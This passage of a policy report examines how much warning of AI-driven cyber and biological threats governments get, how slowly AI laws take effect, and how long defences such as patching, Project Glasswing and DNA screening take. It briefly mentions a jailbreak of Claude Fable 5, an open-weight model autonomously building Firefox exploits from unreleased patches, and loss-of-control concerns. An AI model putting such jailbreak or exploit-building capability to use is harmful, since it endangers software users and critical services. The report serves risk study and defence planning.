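Late evidence does not by itself justify a pause. Someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, or fairly easy to control, could expect proof to come late and still think the drawbacks of a pause outweigh its benefits. Irving's case also depends on the high estimate of the risk. But a warning without a date can be enough to start work. The American government began preparing after Szilard's letter, even though the letter would not have set F as this report defines it.

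### Warnings that worked

The best example of a timely warning is Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests detected the model's hacking ability only after it had emerged, but while the model was still inside the company, so Anthropic restricted its release. Defenders then had about seven months before anyone could download a model that was probably comparable.

OpenAI also acted before it was certain, restricting internal work with Astra in August, about three months before it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. It moved from "we cannot rule it out" to a definite judgement, which has not happened with the lower biology thresholds.

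Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*, report that on 2 December the US government warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found flaws in some cryptographic methods used online and were working with the government. The warning came before any publicly known attack, but if two companies found such flaws independently, a hostile state with good models might find them too.

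All three warnings concern computers, where tests are easy to repeat and their results are hard to dispute. They also depended on companies looking for the danger and choosing to disclose what they found. There has been no comparable warning in biology, where a convincing test of the whole attack would itself be dangerous.

### How much warning to expect

The table sets out four warnings and the events that followed them.

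| Warning | What followed | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025: OpenAI says its models are "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats | July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology | 5 months |
| April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | November 2026: anyone can download a model about as good as Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges | 7 months |
| June 2026: the Five Eyes warn of growing cyber risk | September 2026: AI-assisted attacks begin to rise | 2 to 3 months |
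| August 2026: OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | November 2026: OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical | 3 months |

Only part of this is warning time in the strict sense, A − F. Mythos Preview already had its hacking skills when Anthropic announced it, so the warning time for most defenders was about minus one month. For Astra it was at most about three months and possibly zero, since the August model may already have had the capability. A government should plan on no warning before a new hacking capability appears, and assume the diffusion lag is all the time it has to prepare.

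Whether the danger from biological weapons would be noticed in time depends on how much help counts as dangerous. The "on the cusp" statement came only months before OpenAI began treating its models as High. A government that took it as a warning about typical novices carrying out mass-casualty attacks has had 22 months' warning so far, and that capability has probably not arrived. For trained teams developing new weapons, the equivalent warning may have been Anthropic's remark in 2026 that its judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models. If this second capability is one to two years away, governments still have useful warning, provided they don't wait for a definite test result.

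There is too little evidence to estimate how much warning would precede a loss of control. A warning came weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI resumed training.

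## How long governments take to act

The fastest recent law on frontier AI took a year to get from proposal to enforceable power, and the slowest took more than five. A government that waits for a clear warning before it starts to legislate loses all of that time from its slack. Governments can sometimes act much faster, as they did one evening in June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department took two leading models offline.

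### From proposal to enforceable power

The table gives the dates for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A law counts as enforceable from the month when a government can penalise a developer for breaking it. Each duration is the number of calendar months between two dates, so it could be off by up to a month.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Enforceable | Months to adopt | Months from adoption to enforcement | Total months |
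| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 37 | 27 | 64 |
| SB 53, by itself | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| SB 53, counted from its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 | 13 | 22 |

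The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added some during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Developers had to follow these rules from August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them or fine developers until August 2026, 45 months after ChatGPT's release.

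How long California took to act depends on when one starts counting. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. SB 53 is less demanding than SB 1047, omitting its requirements that developers hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

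New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act within three months of its introduction, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. More than half of the 22 months from introduction to taking effect come after her signature. A delay like this gives companies time to comply and regulators time to hire staff, but it is the easiest part of the process to shorten, because legislators can set an earlier effective date.

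The laws also differ in what they let a government do. The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California and New York can fine developers that don't publish their safety plans or report serious incidents, but neither law lets the state block a model because it is dangerous.

A new hacking skill probably takes 6 to 15 months to go from a frontier model to widespread criminal use. Only SB 53, at 12 months, falls within that range. A legislature that starts work when the skill appears will usually finish after the first wave of attacks.

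### The Commerce Department's order

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. Because it could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order.

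The department could move this fast because it already had the legal power. Lawfare explains that American export law covers technology as well as goods, and treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security called this one unprecedented in its breadth. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

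The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, later said under questioning that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. The government did not publish its reasons at the time, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

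The order lasted 18 days. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July.

### What such an order can and cannot do

An order like this can stop a company from offering a model that runs on servers the company controls. It can also give a government leverage, as it did when Anthropic made commitments to get its models back.

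A government can do very little about a model that people have already downloaded. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that officials can track. The order worked at all because Anthropic's servers were a kind of chokepoint, which open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro don't have.

On paper the order also left Americans free to use both models, so it would not have stopped an American attacker, or Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos 5 to help build its successor. An export licence does not require anyone to test a model or set a standard it has to meet.

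The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. Anthropic might also have been able to use an exemption for widely distributed software. If it applies, that exemption presumably protects open-weight models even more clearly. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) questions whether export law lets the government decide who may use an AI system, as opposed to who may receive the technology. The department withdrew the order without settling the question, so a future order could be challenged in court just when the government needs it.

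### Why Amodei thinks policy is a year behind

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now did most of the programming at the big AI companies. Congress, by contrast, can take several years to pass one law. Amodei welcomed policymakers' new willingness to act but worried that their early actions were "at least a year out of step" with AI.

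That figure is the essay's judgement rather than a calculation, but the dates above allow a rough check. Anthropic had found Mythos Preview's hacking ability by March 2026. New York's transparency law takes effect 10 months after that. If California passes the testing rules its legislators proposed in December 2026 as quickly as it passed SB 53, they will take effect in January 2028, 22 months after Anthropic's finding. So a year looks about right for transparency rules but too short for binding tests.

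Anthropic had spent years asking for transparency rather than tests, even while it warned in 2024 that governments had eighteen months to act. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but did not know what form the danger would take, how to test for it or what would reduce it. A detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the main risks. Transparency rules would make developers disclose their tests and report incidents, and legislators could use that evidence to write narrower laws later. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315.

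Amodei thinks Mythos Preview ended that stage by proving that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, with biological risks perhaps soon to follow. The essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before they carry passengers. It proposes that models above a set amount of computing power undergo mandatory tests by a qualified third party for four risks:

- cyberattacks
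- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could accelerate the other three

The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models' weights and report incidents promptly.

Anthropic's own experience is the strongest support for Amodei's earlier caution. Amodei writes that when the company gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy within weeks, but a legislature that makes the same mistake may need years to correct it.

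### The Collingridge dilemma

Amodei's essay connects this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, which the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, it is fairly easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

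Open-weight models are an extreme case, because a government can act only before the developer publishes the weights, when the danger is still uncertain. Hosted models can also become hard to withdraw. Anthropic objected to the Commerce Department's order partly because it recalled a commercial product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

The evidence dilemma is about how much proof to wait for before acting. Waiting looks worse given Collingridge's point that a technology becomes harder to control in the meantime. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct and keeping options open. Transparency laws fit that advice because a state can repeal them easily. They fit it less well if they take the place of powers that a government will need at short notice.

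### Where the current proposals stand

By early December 2026, none of the main new proposals had become law.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | Require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments from the largest developers | Introduced on 23 July; no floor vote by mid-September |
| Great American AI Act (US House) | Create a federal framework and bar state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft from June, never introduced |
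| Anthropic's draft bill (US) | Require outside evaluations and let the government ask a court to block a model | Leaked on 16 October; Anthropic has said it will revise it |
| AB 1 (California) | Put independent evaluators inside large developers and let the state suspend a model in an emergency | Introduced on 7 December |
| SB 27 (California) | Let the state limit the computing power that developers spend on AI research | Introduced on 7 December |
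| SB 11 (California) | Impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI | Introduced on 7 December |
| Manchester Compact (Britain) | Commit countries to human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Announced on 30 November; Britain will seek agreement in 2027 |

Congress has moved slowly even on AI bills with support from both parties. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when a new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to start again unless it passes in this Congress's last few weeks.

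A principle can change a lot when it is drafted as legislation, as Anthropic's bill shows. In June, Amodei suggested that models be tested by a government agency, or by private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, which would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The draft requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but not the harm of leaving it available. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) adds that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

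Hashim argues that Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He considers its provisions on company security and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

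California is now the most likely source of binding rules in the United States. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that AB 1 would require developers to assess severe threats before using a model internally and before releasing it, closing a gap in most existing testing. The state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27 would go further by letting the same office delay the use of new models in AI research. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both bills and says politicians would not have come close to considering SB 27 a year ago.

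AB 1 would restore some of what California lost when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. That bill included outside checks and shutdowns in February 2024, and the state took 34 months to propose them again. The legislature starts its main work on 4 January 2027, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026). Ordinary Californian laws take effect the January after they pass, but an urgency measure passed by a two-thirds majority can take effect as soon as the governor signs it. In a social media post quoted by Newsweek, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both 2027 bills, warned that there is little time to get them right because full recursive self-improvement might begin in 2027. A federal law overriding state laws could also cancel California's rules before anyone has used them.

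British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international AI agreement called the Manchester Compact. He has indicated that a dedicated British AI law should come afterwards. A statement of principles could be ready within the year, but an agreement that countries can check would take far longer. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's observation that the systems for verifying nuclear arms treaties took decades to build, and that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

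### Slow laws and powers prepared in advance

Slowness has advantages. Amodei accepts that governments have grave powers and usually should not use them hastily. If the EU had finished its AI Act in a year, the law would have had no rules for general-purpose models. The Commerce Department's order is the best recent evidence for acting slowly. An official used a broad power overnight, without giving public reasons, and caused a worldwide shutdown that the government reversed within three weeks.

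But the order also shows how to combine slow legislation with fast action. Congress passed the export control law behind the order in 2018, after the usual debate, and eight years later the department used that law to act in one evening. Legislators could do the same for AI by debating a power now, limiting it carefully and specifying the evidence that would trigger it.

In the earlier example, the first attack came after 18 months and the government took 12 months to decide and 12 to build, so its slack was minus 6 months. If a law had already given an agency the authority and the money, and the agency had taken one month to decide, the slack would have been 18 − (1 + 12), or plus 5 months.

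Legislators have to choose the trigger before they know what the danger will look like, which is Collingridge's problem again. A fixed test score may become meaningless once every new model reaches it. One answer is to let a regulator update the details. The European Commission, for example, can change the computing-power threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models without a new law. Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so only Congress could update either.

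The trigger also has to work early enough. A court that has to find an imminent risk of catastrophe may act in time to stop a company from releasing a hosted model, but an open-weight model could be impossible to recall before anyone can show that an attack is near. AB 1's emergency orders would be much faster, but officials would be more likely to misuse them. A legislature could reduce that risk by requiring published reasons and making each order expire within weeks unless a court extends it. The Commerce Department's order had neither safeguard.

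Powers prepared in advance are easiest to justify for measures that a government can reverse, such as suspending a hosted model for a few weeks. They are harder to justify for a long moratorium, which would do more damage if the alarm were false. California's legislators could therefore reasonably pass AB 1's emergency power before they decide on SB 11, since that power would be useful whether or not SB 11 passes.

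## How long defences take to build

A software maker can often fix a serious flaw within two weeks, but a typical organisation then takes six weeks to three months to install the fix. AISI found in July that open-weight models take four to seven months to match the hacking skills of leading models, so some cyber defences can be ready before attackers have those skills. Most defences against a new pathogen take years, because they need laws, factories or clinical trials, so few could be ready in that time.

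### Avoiding, withstanding and repairing harm

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They divide such measures into three kinds, according to where they act on the path from misuse to disaster. For a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure, examples would be:

- **Avoidance**, which makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt: an international agreement that helps countries find and prosecute cyberterrorists
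- **Defence**, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed: AI that finds and fixes software flaws before attackers use them
- **Remedy**, which limits the damage once an attack has succeeded: backup power for hospitals

Avoidance and defence can affect the first attack only if they are in place before it happens. A remedy that arrives late can still help with later attacks, and it often works whatever the cause. A hospital generator, for example, works even if nobody predicted how the power would fail. A government that expects negative slack should therefore probably spend more on remedies than one that expects to be ready in time.

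AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by one of the same researchers, uses road safety as a precedent. Thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. This is an encouraging sign that societies can adapt, but the adaptation was slow, since cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall.

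### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. Someone first has to find the flaw, check that it is real and report it to the people who maintain the code. They write, test and release a fix, and then every user has to install it. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix is released if that is sooner.

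| Step | Recent figure |
| --- | --- |
| Maintainers fix a serious flaw | 2 weeks on average, for flaws found by Mythos Preview |
| Attackers begin using a serious flaw after its disclosure | 3 days on average, for flaws they are known to have used |
| Organisations install the fix | Median of 43 days in one study and 87 in another |

The two-week figure comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It presumably excludes flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed.

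The figure for attackers comes from the security company Rapid7, which tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using between July and September (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

Installing fixes is the slowest step. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that the median time to install a fix everywhere had risen from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already using and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's data end in February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so the delays may have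 changed since.

*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,293 firms, 86% to 97% of unfixed serious flaws had been open for more than 90 days. These percentages are a poor guide to how long a typical fix takes, because flaws that never get fixed build up in any list of unfixed flaws.

If attackers need three days and defenders need 43 to 87, a typical organisation is exposed for six to twelve weeks. But attackers often take longer than three days. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed use in an attack for 1,656 flaws on the US government's list. Only 23% had a confirmed use within a week of publication, compared with 71% in Rapid7's data.

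Both figures are probably biased. Rapid7 looked at newly exploited flaws over a single quarter, which may over-represent flaws that attackers used quickly. The government list began in November 2021, so flaws that attackers had already used for years were given dates that are too late. It seems safest to assume that attackers use some flaws within days and many others long after a fix exists.

Attackers never use most software flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly published flaws in 2026 by early November, while Rapid7 counted 43 serious ones that attackers started using in one quarter. Organisations have coped with slow patching partly because turning a flaw into a working attack took skill and time. If AI makes that step quick and easy, attackers could use many more of the flaws that organisations have safely ignored.

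### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the main example so far of managed access, in which a developer gives a powerful model to chosen defenders before anyone else. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026). Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

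In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 more partners to Project Glasswing in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October it combined the project with a scheme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

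After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But most partners don't publish how many flaws they have fixed in their own products, so outsiders can't tell how well this part of the project worked.

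Anthropic also searched for security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records an early version of the figures. The counts are cumulative and include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
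| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received reports of about 650 flaws a month and fixed about 100. At that pace, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 that remained in November, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or describe flaws that someone else had already found.

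Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had left more than 60% of those early reports without a fix after five months. Anthropic said in May that the number of fixes was low partly because most reports were less than 90 days old, but that no longer explains the lack of fixes for the early reports.

### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 217 fixes, and says that only 15 of them came after early September. The figures differ, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), because VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of reports, while the dashboard counts every released fix Anthropic knows about, whether or not the maintainer replied. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026)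 reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, so it gained about 200 while the ledger gained 15. The ledger seems badly out of date, and the dashboard's 629 is probably the better figure.

VulnCheck's criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Anthropic says 94.2% of the flaws that outside security firms checked were real, but those firms had checked only about a sixth of the total. That 94.2% also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

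Anthropic sent 45 security reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck found that, of the 34 published reports, the maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and not yet assessed nine. Projects with less thoroughly checked code may have received more useful reports.

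VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful head start for defenders would also result in few attacks, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a June post on the security blog Schneier on Security, criticised Anthropic for releasing too little detail for anyone to judge its claims. Some of that secrecy is unavoidable, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But the secrecy means the public record mainly covers the open-source part of the project, where fixing is slowest.

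The bottleneck is how fast people can check and fix software flaws. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and some maintainers asked it to slow down. In October it began letting projects request scans and sort the results themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. This moves the work to volunteers without reducing it. Money may help more, and in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to pay for fixing flaws, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

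Companies that fix their own code can move much faster because they don't have to persuade anyone else to accept the fix. Users of a separate Anthropic tool, which runs on a publicly available model, fixed over 2,100 flaws in their own code in its first three weeks. Glasswing's head start lasted about seven months, until anyone could download a comparable model. That was probably long enough for a large software company to fix the worst flaws in its own products, but too short for volunteers working through thousands of reports.

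### Hospitals and utilities

Finding flaws in Microsoft's or Apple's software does little to protect a hospital that cannot install the fixes. Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations" because they run critical systems but spend too little on security. These organizations often depend on old equipment and compete with banks for the same few security specialists. Until now, many have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce.

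Such organisations also have good reasons to be careful with updates. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. A utility has to test a fix while keeping the service running.

Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The government would decide which organisations need help most, turn AI models into tools those organisations can use, and send engineers to install them. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and fix flaws in hospital equipment, with simulated hospitals for testing. Training enough specialists could take years, so such help is unlikely to reach most hospitals within one diffusion lag.

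### Six versions of Firefox

A published fix can help an attacker, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to see where the flaw was. The period between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines is called the patch gap. Security experts have long known about it, but exploiting it took a lot of time and skill.

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could build attacks on software using only fixes that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Researchers used GLM-5.3 on computers with no internet connection. The model built successful attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. Each attack cost about $1,000 and required no human help. An attacker could have used them to steal files from the computer of a person who visited a malicious page.

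The researchers could not repeat the result with Google Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might make it possible. The experiment also doesn't show how an attacker would get people to visit the page, or whether security software would detect the attack.

Even so, it weakens the case for relying on fast fixes alone. Glasswing led to hundreds of fixes in Firefox, and an attacker could have learned from each one about a flaw that many users still had. A project that finds more flaws therefore has to deliver fixes faster, or it may make users less safe for a while. Browsers are one of the easier cases, because they usually update themselves. Bogaart and colleagues point out that phones and home routers have patch gaps too, and many routers get updates only if the owner installs them.

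### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, provided a test of emergency patching in October 2026. Security researchers had found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could turn them into an attack, so the bugs stayed unfixed. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security company Calif turned them into one with some help from AI (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The flaws could have let attackers take over websites without a password.

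| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 October | First known attempts to use the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP releases fixes for four versions; attempts increase soon afterwards |
| 26 October | PHP describes a third, much less likely flaw and leaves it for a routine update |
| 30 October | Whittaker reports that mass hacking has been "largely averted" |

The first attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws came four days before patches were available (Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). TechTarget later reported that word of the flaws had leaked, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites.

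Once the fixes were out, many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Many servers were also running versions too old to receive a fix from PHP. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes patching on a worldwide scale. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass break-ins.

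The episode shows that the people who run much of the web can act within days when the danger is obvious and everyone is paying attention. Fast patching probably helped prevent the worst outcome, but the attack may also have been hard to carry out on ordinary websites.

Operators cannot mount an emergency response like this for a new flaw every day, and Microsoft has released record numbers of security updates for three months in a row. PHP's maintainers seem to have understood this when they left the third flaw for a routine release, because it needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). But the bugs from 2024 had also seemed harmless until someone with better tools looked at them again.

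### Screening DNA orders and spotting outbreaks

A biological attack can spread from person to person while defenders are still working out what it is. The biosecurity researcher who writes as oliviahelens works at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and helped write its recommendations on biological defence. In them, the institute argues that attackers are held back mostly by a lack of knowledge, and defenders mostly by physical limits such as factory capacity. If so, AI will help attackers more than defenders. Novices in laboratory trials also lacked hands-on skill, so knowledge isn't the only thing holding attackers back. But defenders still face a larger physical task, because an attacker needs only one small laboratory, while a defender may need equipment for a whole country.

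Some companies that make DNA to order already check who their customers are and whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen. An attacker can look for a company that doesn't, so screening works much better if the law requires it. A bill in Congress, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would require it. A presidential order of May 2025 asked for a new federal screening framework within 90 days, but over a year later the Institute for Progress was still asking the government to produce it.

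Screening software already exists, and screening needs no new factory or clinical trial, so most of the time would go on passing a law and letting companies prepare to comply. One to two years is a reasonable estimate, given that California's SB 53 took 12 months to pass and take effect, and New York's RAISE Act 22 months. An American law would still leave foreign suppliers free to sell without checks.

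Early detection depends mainly on money. The Institute for Progress wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to spend $80 million a year on a warning system. It would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. Ordinary tests look for particular germs, so they can miss a new one. The CDC already collects samples from travellers, sewage and hospitals, so it could probably expand the system over one to two years.

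If cases double each week, detecting an outbreak two weeks earlier means finding it at a quarter of the size. But early detection helps only if officials act on the warning and have the means to respond.

### Protective equipment and cleaner air

Respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, work against almost any airborne pathogen, so governments can buy them before they know what the threat will be. They have to buy early, because in 2020 hospitals ran short for months when every country wanted masks at once and factories could not expand fast enough. The Institute for Progress wants steady funding for the Strategic National Stockpile, the American reserve of emergency medical supplies. If factories have spare capacity, a government could probably fill a useful reserve in one to two years, starting with masks for hospital staff and people who run power and water supplies.

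Cleaning the air inside buildings would protect people without requiring them to do anything. Two promising methods are far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air, and glycol vapours. The Institute for Progress recommends large trials, then new building standards and incentives for owners to install the equipment. Trials could take a couple of years, and equipping enough buildings to slow a pandemic would take much longer. Reaching beyond hospitals, schools and other priority buildings within five years looks optimistic.

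### Vaccines and the 100-day goal

Building vaccine factories and testing methods in advance takes years, and making a vaccine after an outbreak begins takes months. Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast by past standards. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost 11 months later, on 2 December. At the end of 2021, about four in ten people worldwide had still not had a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine.

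In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine ready to authorise and manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. G7 leaders backed the goal. Repeating the Covid-19 process slightly faster would not meet it, because Pfizer and BioNTech took 105 days just to get from the start of their main trial, on 27 July 2020, to announcing its first results on 9 November.

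Reaching the goal would therefore require much of the work to be done beforehand. Scientists would have to develop and test vaccines against each important family of viruses, then adapt the closest one to the new threat. Regulators would have to agree in advance what evidence they would accept in place of a full trial. Factories would have to keep staff and equipment ready, which the Institute for Progress calls "warm-base" manufacturing. These preparations would take at least five years, and they would help less against an engineered pathogen unlike anything scientists had prepared for.

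Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would arrive late in a fast outbreak. If cases kept doubling every week, they would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. A government that funds only vaccines would lack the detection and respirators it needs to hold the outbreak back until a vaccine is available.

### How much AI can speed up defence

AI helps defenders most where the work is mainly writing and checking code. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write fixes and catch flaws before they release new software. It can also help rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of mistake. If developers came to trust such tools, fixing a flaw could take hours instead of two weeks.

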